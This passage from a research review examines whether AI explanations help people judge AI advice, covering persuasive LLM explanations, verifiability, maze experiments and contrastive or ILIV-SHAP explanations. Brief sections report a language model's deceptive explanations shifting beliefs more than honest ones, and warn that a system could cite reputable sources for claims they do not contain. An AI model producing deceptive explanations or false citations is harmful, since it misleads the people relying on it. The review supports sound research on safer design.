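Bansal and colleagues used a one-step workflow, so they could not tell who had abandoned their own answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues used two steps. They asked 283 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, based on a table of grades, credits and family background. After each answer, participants saw the AI's recommendation, which was right for 11 of the 15 students, and could change their answer. Some saw only the recommendation. Others also saw how much each fact about the student had counted, shown as coloured highlighting in the table, as a bar chart or as text.

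When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 43% of the time, or 48% when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. That is a sensitivity of about 0.36, slightly below the 0.43 in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, where nobody saw an explanation. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it provides no evidence that explanations made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

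The form of the explanation appeared to matter a great deal, even though all three formats showed the same type of information. Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and the bar chart multiplied them by 4.9, while highlighting had no detectable effect. A 6.5-fold increase in the odds would raise a 36% chance of switching to 79%. The estimate for text is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 21.7.

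It also describes only people with no previous experience of AI, because the researchers' model allowed text to affect experienced people differently. For them the multiplier works out at about 1.8. The raw switching rates for people who saw text show the contrast:

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience of AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Some experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

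The inexperienced group followed nearly three-quarters of the recommendations that contradicted them, and the rate was almost the same for right and wrong recommendations. The experienced group was more selective, but only about as selective as participants overall.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers had planned to answer other questions and analysed switching after the fact. They also collected the data in two rounds, so some of the apparent effect of text could come from differences between the rounds. In the first round, people saw no explanation or highlighting, and the researchers had fixed the recommendations in advance. In the second, people saw text or bar charts, and the recommendations came from a real statistical model held to the same accuracy.

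People took about half as long to give their second answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, a ratio similar to the one in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment with spoken diagnoses. They spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 45% of cases. So people mostly read explanations when the AI contradicts them, which is also when a persuasive explanation can change their decision.

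### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing such explanations in a more persuasive style makes a difference. They had GPT-4o predict either whether a school student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income, and it was right in roughly 70% of cases. A quarter of the 320 participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style, displayed word by word as in a chatbot.

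This experiment included a recommendation-only condition, which the study by Bansal and colleagues lacked, and the outcome was similar. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The somewhat persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the increase tapered off with the extreme style. The researchers had predicted that stronger persuasion would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but neither prediction held.

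In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The one-step task does not show whose answers the AI changed. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the researchers also generated explanations with newer models. They found the text similar enough to expect the same pattern, but did not test these explanations on people.

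In the evidence so far, the length of an explanation affects agreement more than its style does. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to label short news extracts as left, centre or right. After giving a first answer, participants saw a label from GPT-4o with either a one-sentence explanation or a three-point explanation about twice as long. They changed 7.5% of their answers after the brief version and 19.9% after the detailed one, so the odds of a change were roughly three times as high with the detailed version.

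There is no objectively correct label for a news extract, so the researchers used the political leaning that a media-rating organisation assigns to the publisher. The AI matched this reference about half the time. With the reference standing in for the right answer, the published counts give the two switching rates:

| | Brief explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's label matched the reference: participant changed to the matching label | 4 of 31 (13%) | 12 of 28 (43%) |
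| Only the participant's label matched the reference: participant abandoned it | 5 of 23 (22%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |

Both rates are 30 percentage points higher with the detailed explanation. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and participants matched the reference in 47% of cases both before and after seeing the AI's label. Their confidence still rose, by about as much when the AI's label differed from the reference as when it matched.

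The whole experiment contains only 51 changed answers, so these percentages are rough. The researchers also generated the two kinds of explanation separately, and GPT-4o gave a different label for eight of the 60 articles when it had to write a longer justification. The difference in switching remained when they excluded those articles. The changed labels mean that asking a language model for a longer explanation can alter its recommendation.

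Neither experiment used people doing their usual work. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) came closer. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 real proposals, making 3,002 decisions to pass or reject. One group worked alone, another saw only the AI's recommendations, and a third also saw written reasons for them. According to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the proposals came from a 2024 competition on health equity, 72 of the evaluators were experts, and GPT-4 supplied the advice.

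Evaluators who had the AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. The written reasons increased compliance but did not lead to better decisions than recommendations alone. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that the reasons led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

The researchers have since revised the paper, and Wright (2026) quotes the newer version in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. In that version, only the bare recommendations improved decisions, but in the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI did better than people working alone. It is therefore unclear whether recommendations with reasons were better than no AI. In both versions, adding reasons increased compliance without improving decisions. In the newer version, a separate expert panel judged the quality of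 the decisions, which is a sensible standard but cannot show which proposals would have succeeded.

Reasons can also sway people on moral questions. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. In most of them, either a group of six actors or a supposed AI (actually recordings in a synthetic voice) gave an answer that the researchers had chosen because it went against prevailing moral norms. People conformed much more when the AI added a sentence or two of philosophical justification than when it gave only an answer, by 0.8 standard deviations on the researchers' index. Conformity to the AI with reasons did not differ detectably from conformity to the actors.

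The groups did differ in how people conformed. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same people wrote privately, compared with 3% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons changed people's actual opinions. That is plausible, but people have little motive to tell a machine something different from what they write privately, and their spoken and private answers also matched when the AI gave no reasons. The paper's description of the index is also confusing, because the index measures distance from reference answers taken from the uninfluenced control group, yet a small distance counts as conformity. Since the dilemmas have no agreed answers, the experiment tests how persuasive reasons are but not whether they help people judge advice.

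### What people do with the reasons

One of several mechanisms researchers have proposed for this pattern is that people take the presence of reasons as a sign of competence. This is a fair rule of thumb with human advisers, because someone who can explain an answer has usually thought about it. It would explain why random highlighting increased acceptance in Lai and Tan's experiment, and why Marusich and colleagues found neutral reasons at least as effective as persuasive ones. Interviews by Venerina and colleagues also support it. People who heard only the AI's answers suggested that it was undertrained, while people who heard the same answers with reasons described it as well informed about ethics.

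But in the news experiment, a brief explanation did not raise agreement as much as a detailed one, so the effect does not depend only on whether a reason is given. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators complied more when the written reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. People seem to judge an AI's competence partly by how full and coherent its explanation is. A language model can produce a full and coherent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so these qualities are poor evidence that the recommendation is correct.

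Another possibility is that people read the explanation instead of the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 16 ward managers and nurses while they decided whether to accept six proposed changes to a shift schedule. Each person did this once with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without.

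| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of viewing time on the advice | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Median share of viewing time on the schedule | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Average number of changes accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |

The explanations shifted attention from the schedule to the advice. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that they reduced the need to check the schedule by eye. But some shift is inevitable when there is more text to read, and acceptance of the advice hardly changed. The explanations were only a few words long and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect, so this is evidence that explanations draw attention away from the case, but not that this makes people more likely to accept the advice.

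Bansal and colleagues found more direct signs of the same habit. Among participants who mentioned using the highlighting, 27% in the beer task and 32% in the book task said it helped them read faster. Only 17% in those tasks said they used it to check the AI's reasoning. Reading this way is dangerous when the AI is wrong, because the highlighting marks the words that support its answer. If the AI labels a review positive when it opens warmly but ends in disappointment, the highlighting falls on the opening, and a person who reads no further will agree with the AI. Wright quotes a similar conclusion from the revised paper on innovation proposals, that the written reasons replaced "independent verification".

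This doesn't fully explain the results either. In the experiments by Spillner and Wang and their colleagues, people had already studied the case and given an answer before they saw any explanation, and fuller explanations still went with more switching. A simpler account fits these results. An explanation of this kind argues for one side, so someone who disagrees with the AI gets new points in favour of its answer and none in favour of her own. She can reasonably move towards the AI's answer, and would do so even if it were wrong. In the LSAT task, for example, the researcher who prepared the explanations wrote a supporting argument for every option, so participants who saw a wrong recommendation also saw a competent argument for it.

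### Wrong reasons for right answers

An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer. If people judged recommendations by their reasons, they would tend to reject such answers. Spillner and colleagues accidentally tested something close to this when they hid an instruction in one explanation to catch inattentive participants. The instruction was to choose the plainly incorrect answer, which contradicted both the student's record and the AI's own recommendation. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction.

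These participants did about as well on the task as people whom the researchers had tested in person, so they weren't careless in general. But the hidden instruction came with the easiest case, in which everyone had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, and they had no need to read further. The result shows that the content of an explanation matters little when the AI agrees with someone, but people might still notice an absurd reason for a recommendation that contradicted them.

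When people notice a bad reason, they don't necessarily draw the right conclusion from it. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Some explanations highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", and others highlighted gendered words, such as "he" or "she". Participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw gendered words, because they suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. Their suspicion was understandable, but it didn't help them find the errors, because an AI that relies on an improper cue can still be right about a particular person. Such an explanation could still help someone audit the whole system for bias.

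Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which a language model's deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than its honest ones did. If that also holds for decisions, designers cannot count on readers to notice when an explanation is false.

### The average across experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Including an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference to this result. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues cite, made a comparison more relevant to designers, between showing the AI's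 prediction with an explanation and showing the prediction alone. It found that explanations built from input features or rules often do not improve decisions.

The average in the 2024 analysis includes experiments where the AI was better than the person, in which human-AI combinations tended to lose accuracy, and experiments where the person was better, in which they tended to gain it. An explanation that makes people more likely to follow the AI's advice would help in some of these experiments and hurt in others. The analysis also relies largely on comparisons between experiments, and those with explanations may have used different tasks, participants and AI systems from those without.

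A meta-analysis of performance also cannot detect changes in reliance that cancel out, such as the 30-point rise in both switching rates in the news experiment. Opposite effects in different tasks, like those Bansal and colleagues found for book and beer reviews, cancel out too.

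## When an explanation helps people catch the AI's errors

Explanations have reduced overreliance in a few experiments, mostly where people could easily check the explanation against the case. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue from such results that overreliance is partly a choice. A person who receives a recommendation can accept it, check it, or work out the answer alone. Accepting takes almost no effort but lets the AI's errors through. The other two options take effort, which people weigh, often without noticing, against how much a right answer matters to them.

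Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *q*, avoiding an error is worth *b* to the person, and checking costs her *c* in time and effort. If a check catches every error, it is worth making when

*qb* > *c*.

An explanation can reduce overreliance by making the AI's recommendation easier to check. If reading the explanation takes as much work as solving the case, checking is no easier and people keep accepting what the AI recommends.

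Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this is why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit, since the reviews were easy enough to judge without help and the arguments about the LSAT questions were hard to follow. Both suggestions are plausible, but one could attribute almost any disappointing result to an easy task or a hard explanation after the fact. A fair test has to deliberately vary how hard the task and the explanation are, which Vasconcelos and colleagues did in five experiments, four of them with predictions registered in advance.

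### Five experiments with mazes

The experiments involved 731 online workers. For each maze, a simulated AI recommended one of four possible exits, only one of which was correct. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. The explanation was the AI's route to the exit it recommended. When the recommendation was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

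| What the researchers varied | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size, with or without a highlighted route | 340 | The route reduced overreliance on 50 × 50 mazes, with no detectable effect on 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 |
| Highlighted route or written directions | 170 | Less overreliance with the highlighted route on 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 mazes |
| How clearly the route showed an error | 31 | No overreliance when the line changed colour at the wall |
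| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| Pay that people would give up for an explanation | 76 | They gave up more on harder mazes and for the highlighted route |

In the first experiment, the researchers had expected the route to help on medium mazes too, but it did not. On the largest mazes, it also made people more accurate overall. Greater suspicion of the AI alone would have made them less accurate, because the AI was usually right.

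The written directions (such as "left, up, right") contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to trace each step on the maze themselves. Overreliance was no lower or higher with these directions than with the recommendation alone. The presence of directions therefore did not by itself persuade more people to follow the AI, although explanations seem to have had that effect in other experiments.

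The third experiment tested how far overreliance could fall. In one version, the highlighting stopped where the route hit a wall. This was not clearly better than the ordinary highlighting. In the other, the line turned blue after the wall, and nobody accepted a wrong recommendation. But only 15 people saw the blue line, and each met about three AI errors, so the true rate of accepting wrong recommendations could still be several per cent.

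The bonus changed *b* instead of *c*. The AI was wrong on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the mazes, so checking one would earn a participant, on average, a fraction of a cent at the lower bonus rate and around ten cents at the higher one. The larger bonus reduced overreliance, and the highlighted route again reduced it.

In the last experiment, people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's recommendation and earning fewer for solving it with an explanation as well. The offer for the second option started at 50 credits, then fell to 25 if the participant accepted or rose to 75 if she refused. It kept adjusting over five choices to approach the point where she had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for the highlighted route than for written directions. Each difference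 was worth less than two cents, but both were in the direction the theory predicts.

The researchers also expected the benefit of explanations on the hardest mazes to depend on people's *need for cognition*, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They found no such effect, but an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes suggested that the route made less difference to people who enjoy such thinking.

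The mazes were a favourable setting for explanations. The researchers designed the routes so that every wrong recommendation came with a visible error and every right one with a valid route, whereas a real AI can give a sound-looking reason for a wrong answer. To draw the blue line, the software must also detect where the route crosses a wall, and software that can do this could withhold the recommendation without needing a person to check it. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few techniques whose output takes much less work to check than the task takes to do.

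### Why a route is easier to check than a list of weights

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI perform better together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation.

A highlighted route through a maze lets a person check the AI's answer. The person follows the route from the entrance, and if it gets to the exit without crossing a wall, that exit can be reached. Finding a route may mean trying every branch, but checking one takes time proportional to its length. Solutions to many mathematical puzzles are also slow to find and quick to check.

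By contrast, a loan officer who sees a bar chart of the factors behind a recommendation can check that the applicant's income is right, but she can't tell from the chart whether he will repay. Even if the chart describes the AI's calculation perfectly, she still has to decide whether the calculation led to the right answer.

Sometimes such a display reveals an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis that depends on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. When an AI's recommendation is wrong, the reason for it is often credible, so the display reveals no fault. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, as in the experiment with gendered words, so people may reject a correct answer. Even a person who avoids that mistake still has to solve the case herself.

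The same format of explanation can let people verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so. A reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI instead labels a film review as positive and highlights some praise in it, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, which may outweigh the praise.

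An explanation also does not have to describe how the AI actually reached its answer. Much research aims for explanations that do, which are called *faithful*. Faithful explanations are useful to an engineer looking for faults in a system. For a single decision, Fok and Weld argue that a justification the AI constructed afterwards is just as good if the person can check it.

When people can verify recommendations perfectly, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible answers, a person who is right 80% of the time alone, and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. She accepts its answer when it is right and otherwise solves the case herself. If she is equally good at both sets of cases, her expected accuracy is

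*P* + (1 − *P*) × *h* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%,

where *P* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is hers. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the same formula gives 96%, although neither she nor the AI exceeds 80% alone.

As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification. It did in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not show it, and in the remaining three, people also achieved it with only the recommendation and a confidence score. The split is clean, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers chose the explanations before they saw the outcomes.

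An explanation can also confirm that a recommendation is right without being able to show that it is wrong. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is invalid, but another route might still lead to the same exit. A single valid route also would not show which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit, but they did not test this. For some decisions, no display can let people verify the AI's prediction at the time. For example, whether a defendant will be rearrested depends partly on events that have not yet happened.

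### Easy decisions and hard ones

In the maze experiments, explanations helped only when the task was hard. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied a different kind of difficulty and found that explanations helped only when the task was easy. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. The AI's recommendation appeared above the text, and about half the participants also saw highlighting on the words that counted for and against it.

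The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly and where most people in a preliminary test had disagreed with it. The researchers measured difficulty by how much unaided participants disagreed with one another. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8,

which runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when answers are spread evenly over the five professions. A biography that 84% of people assign to the same profession scores 0.2, and one with 60% agreement scores 0.5.

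On easy biographies, people who saw the AI's answer with highlighting accepted fewer of its errors than people who saw the answer alone. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared for the hardest ones. This change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = .039) but not for accuracy (p = .118). Even on the easy biographies, people with highlighting accepted more wrong answers than people working without AI, so the highlighting removed only part of the harm from the AI's recommendation.

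The two results are compatible because a large maze and an ambiguous biography are hard in different ways. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can recognise a valid route. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but the reader remains unsure which answer fits. Highlighting the word "patients" shows the reader why the AI chose "surgeon", but she can reject that reason only if she already has grounds to think the person is a physician.

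When an X-ray is ambiguous, a radiologist may see a shadow without knowing what it is. An overlay that marks the shadow doesn't help her identify it, and this is when she most needs help. Zhang and colleagues suggest using this kind of explanation where people supervise large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on two kinds of problem with right or wrong answers. They recruited university students from scientific and technical fields and paid them for each correct answer. Two experiments used RAVEN puzzles, which show a grid of shapes with the last panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. The third used LSAT questions.

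In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: first alone, then after seeing the AI's recommendation, and finally after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of text written by a language model or a heatmap of the areas that most affected the AI's output. The recommendation made students more accurate. The explanation raised their confidence but did not further improve their accuracy.

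When the AI disagreed with students and was right, they gave the correct answer 64.8% of the time after seeing its recommendation and 62.0% after seeing the explanation. When it disagreed and was wrong, they gave the correct answer 33.7% of the time at both points. So explanations did not help students resolve disagreements, whether the AI was right or wrong, although with so few participants the study could have missed a modest effect. Students who were least sure of their first answer adopted the AI's recommendation 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who were most sure.

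The researchers had told students that the AI was about 76% accurate. The published percentages imply that it was right in only 108 of the 206 disagreements, or 52%. Students who relied on the 76% figure when the AI contradicted them would have trusted the AI too much.

The second experiment compared five groups of 20 students, who each solved ten puzzles. One group worked alone, and the other four saw recommendations from an AI that was wrong on four of the ten puzzles. One of these four groups saw only the recommendation. The other three also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each candidate. None of these additions made students significantly more accurate than the recommendation alone.

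Students recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when they saw written explanations and from 37.5% when they saw probabilities. Each group had only 80 chances to recover, so these rates represent about 13 and 30 recoveries, and the difference across conditions was not statistically significant (p = .055). The groups also solved different puzzles. The written explanations came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a network trained on RAVEN puzzles, and the researchers selected six right and four wrong answers from each. The AI's errors may have been easier to spot in the puzzles shown with probabilities.

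Written explanations worked much better on the LSAT questions. Each group again had 20 students, and the AI, this time ChatGPT-5, was again wrong on four questions out of ten.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 60% |
| Students with the recommendation only | 48.5% |
| Students with the recommendation and a language model's explanations | 72.5% |

Students who saw only the recommendation would have scored higher by accepting it every time. Those who also saw the model's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its errors. If recovery means giving the right answer where the AI was wrong, the two figures imply that these students were right on about 89% of the questions the AI answered correctly. They had therefore become better at telling good recommendations from bad, not just more willing to agree. The experiment had no unaided group, so it cannot show whether students working with the AI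 did better than both students alone and the AI alone.

The language model's explanations also outperformed the short expert arguments that Bansal and colleagues had used without success. Cohen and colleagues suggest that text suits a verbal problem better than a visual one, where the student has to translate sentences back into shapes. The instructions to the two models may also have mattered. The researchers asked for the reasoning behind the best choice in the puzzles, but for one or two sentences about every answer option in the LSAT questions, and they showed students the unedited output. Students could therefore compare the case for the recommended answer with what the model wrote about the other options, much as Fok and Weld's maze solver could compare the routes to all three exits. The two tasks differed in too many other ways for the experiments to show which factor mattered.

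This is one of the few results in which an explanation helped people catch an AI's errors when the researchers had not built those errors into the explanation, so its weaknesses matter. Each group had only 20 students, and the researchers did not calculate beforehand how many they would need. The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery, which is improbable for two different measures and suggests a reporting mistake. The researchers also changed the paper's title and central claim between versions. The current version, from November 2026, concludes that the best form of support depends on the task.

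### Showing the evidence

A written rationale gives people the AI's conclusion from its evidence, but they can check that conclusion if they also see the evidence. This is why the Einstein example works, and fact-checking is a natural place to try the same approach on harder questions.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each assessed eight claims that a language model had labelled true or false. Half of the labels were wrong. Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and everyone could open the two documents the verdict was based on. One group saw a written argument for the verdict, another saw an account of what made the AI more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

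| | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty score only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| With a written case for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| With an account of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

All three groups used the AI's correct verdicts about twice as often as its wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people assess the AI whatever explanation they saw. They may be right, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment does not show how much worse people would have done without it.

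As the last column shows, people who were given a rationale were much less likely to open all the documents, presumably because it seemed to summarise them well enough. They did not make noticeably worse decisions here, but someone who reads only the rationale will miss anything the AI left out or misread.

People can also become so absorbed in the evidence that they ignore the AI. When Warren and colleagues asked participants in early trials to judge whether each claim was true, several read the documents and paid little attention to the recommendation. The researchers then changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. From a designer's point of view, the early participants' approach was reasonable. When a document is short, reading it may be the quickest way to solve the case, and the AI helps mainly by finding it.

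Displays link to sources more often than they show them on the same screen. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how sources, explanations and inconsistencies affect people's reliance on a language model's answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Warren and colleagues report that people in this study relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources, yet clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. Kim and colleagues had checked that the sources were accurate and of high quality, so participants may have responded to reputable names without reading the sources. If so, a system could mislead people by citing a reputable source for a claim the source does not contain.

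Hiding the sources' names does not solve this. When Warren and colleagues left them out, participants looked for other signs of reliability, especially statistics. One participant described evidence with numbers as coming from "respectable sources", although the screen showed no sources.

Inconsistencies are easier to check than sources. If an answer gives a date in one sentence and contradicts it in the next, the reader can see that something is wrong without leaving the page or knowing the subject. Seeing such a contradiction can reduce overreliance, but an answer without one may still be wrong. A designer who edits explanations to read smoothly could remove one of the few kinds of error that a layperson can detect.

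### A check for designers

Before adding an explanation, a designer can ask whether users could check it against the case faster than they could solve the case alone. The answer depends on the user as well as the display. For example, a cardiologist may need only seconds to check a marked segment of a heart trace that a patient couldn't interpret.

How much faster the test must be depends on the AI's accuracy. Let *s* be the time the user needs to solve a case alone and *v* the time she needs to check the explanation. If the check shows that the AI is wrong, which happens in a share 1 − *P* of cases, she still has to solve the case. Her average time is then *v* + (1 − *P*)*s*, which is less than *s* only if

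*v* < *Ps*.

If an AI is right 80% of the time and a case takes five minutes to decide, checking the AI's explanation must take less than four minutes to save time. In a two-step workflow, the user has already worked on the case for five minutes before seeing the AI's recommendation, so an explanation can save time only if she would otherwise have gone back over the case.

An explanation that people can check quickly is not enough if the check doesn't show whether the AI is right, as when the explanation highlights praise in a review. An alert that a patient is allergic to penicillin, with a link to the entry in her record, takes seconds to check, and the check leaves little doubt about whether the allergy is on file.

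A small trial can measure both properties. Some users solve a set of cases alone while others check the AI's recommendations on the same cases. The designer records how long each group takes and how many wrong recommendations the second group catches. The wrong recommendations should be actual errors by the AI, shown with the explanations it gave for them, because explanations written for the trial may expose errors that the AI's own explanations would not.

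## Explaining the disagreement and giving both sides

The radiologist who puts the shadow down to posture might see an ordinary explanation like this:

> The AI recommends pneumonia because of the shadow at the base of the left lung.

This doesn't help her, since she already knows about the shadow. She needs to know why it suggests pneumonia more than posture, and whether anything on the image suggests posture instead. Some designs explain why the AI's answer differs from hers, and others present the case for more than one answer.

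### Comparing the AI's answer with the person's

A *contrastive explanation* compares the AI's answer with the alternative the person probably has in mind:

> Many readers would attribute this shadow to posture. The AI recommends a diagnosis of pneumonia because the edge of the diaphragm is blurred beside the shadow, and this blurring is less common when posture is the cause.

In a one-step workflow, the software doesn't know the radiologist's answer and has to predict it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, did this with a model trained on the choices of people working without AI. Their system scores the AI's answer and the likely human answer on each factor that matters to the decision. If *w* is the weight an expert would give a factor, and *g* is how well an answer does on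 it, the difference is

*w* × (*g* for the AI's answer − *g* for the person's answer).

The explanation covers only the factors where this is not zero, including any on which the person's answer is better. A language model then turns the result into sentences.

The researchers tested the design on 628 online participants, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals and fitness levels. Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with an AI that was right 71% of the time, and then five more alone to measure what they had learned.

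| | Accuracy with the AI | Wrong recommendations accepted | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrastive, with a predicted human answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrastive, with the person's actual first answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who never had AI scored 32% on the last five questions. The predicted comparison's 8-point gain over ordinary explanations is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a question per person, and the researchers measured it only minutes later. People who saw a comparison with a randomly chosen exercise scored 41%, which was not clearly worse than the 47% for the predicted comparison, so part of the benefit may come from comparing any two options. Participants who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking gained the most from the predicted comparison.

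Contrastive explanations did not help people catch the AI's errors, but the experiment made such help unlikely because whenever the AI was wrong, the explanation compared the AI's answer with an even worse one. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the person's answer is right and the AI produces a tailored argument against it.

In the group that answered first, the software gave arguments against people's actual answers. These participants felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a predicted answer before deciding. They also accepted about as many wrong recommendations as everyone else, although answering first has reduced overreliance in other studies. The researchers suspect that an argument against someone's own answer is persuasive enough to cancel that benefit.

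Accuracy and overreliance barely differed between the designs, so underreliance probably didn't change much either. The extra reading time should be small because the text leaves out what the two answers have in common.

### Highlighting what people tend to miss

SHAP is a widely used method for working out how much each input affected an AI's prediction. The inputs that matter most to the AI may be ones the person has already considered. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, developed a variant at Northwestern University called ILIV-SHAP, which marks the inputs that could improve a decision beyond what people already know. For the radiologist, the panel might read:

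> The shadow at the left base raises the estimate by 30 points. The blurred edge of the diaphragm (highlighted) raises it by 14 points. Highlighted findings add information that past readings did not reflect.

The method needs a set of past cases with the decisions people made without AI, the AI's predictions and the true outcomes. It assumes that any information people used has left a trace in their decisions. The calculation has three steps:

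1. Estimate the best result anyone could achieve knowing only the human decisions.
2. Estimate the best result from the human decisions and the AI's predictions together. The difference is the value of what the AI adds.
3. For a single case, recalculate the AI's prediction with different combinations of inputs left out. An input's score is the average amount that including it adds to this value.

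Suppose radiologists read 100 X-rays as clear, but 15 of the patients turn out to have pneumonia. Someone who knows only the readings does best by accepting them all, and is right 85 times. The AI flagged 16 of these X-rays, and ten of those patients had pneumonia. Following the AI on those 16 and the radiologists on the other 84 gives 10 + 79 = 89 right answers, so the AI adds four. The blurred diaphragm gets a high score if it accounts for much of that gain, while the shadow gets a low score if radiologists already take it into account, even if it strongly affects the prediction.

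These scores reflect what past readers missed, so an experienced radiologist may learn nothing new from a highlight. The method can work from ordinary hospital records, though. Guo and colleagues applied the first two steps to archived X-ray reports and five AI models that predicted heart problems. Every model contained useful information missing from the reports, which also contained useful information that the models had missed.

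They tested the highlights on 421 people, who estimated the prices of 12 houses alone and then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. Participants saw one of two AIs with nearly the same accuracy. One of them used two features that the researchers had disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so it had more to add to what participants could work out themselves. The table shows how far the average error fell, in percentage points of the house price:

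| | AI with more to add | AI with less to add |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Prediction with SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Prediction with SHAP and ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

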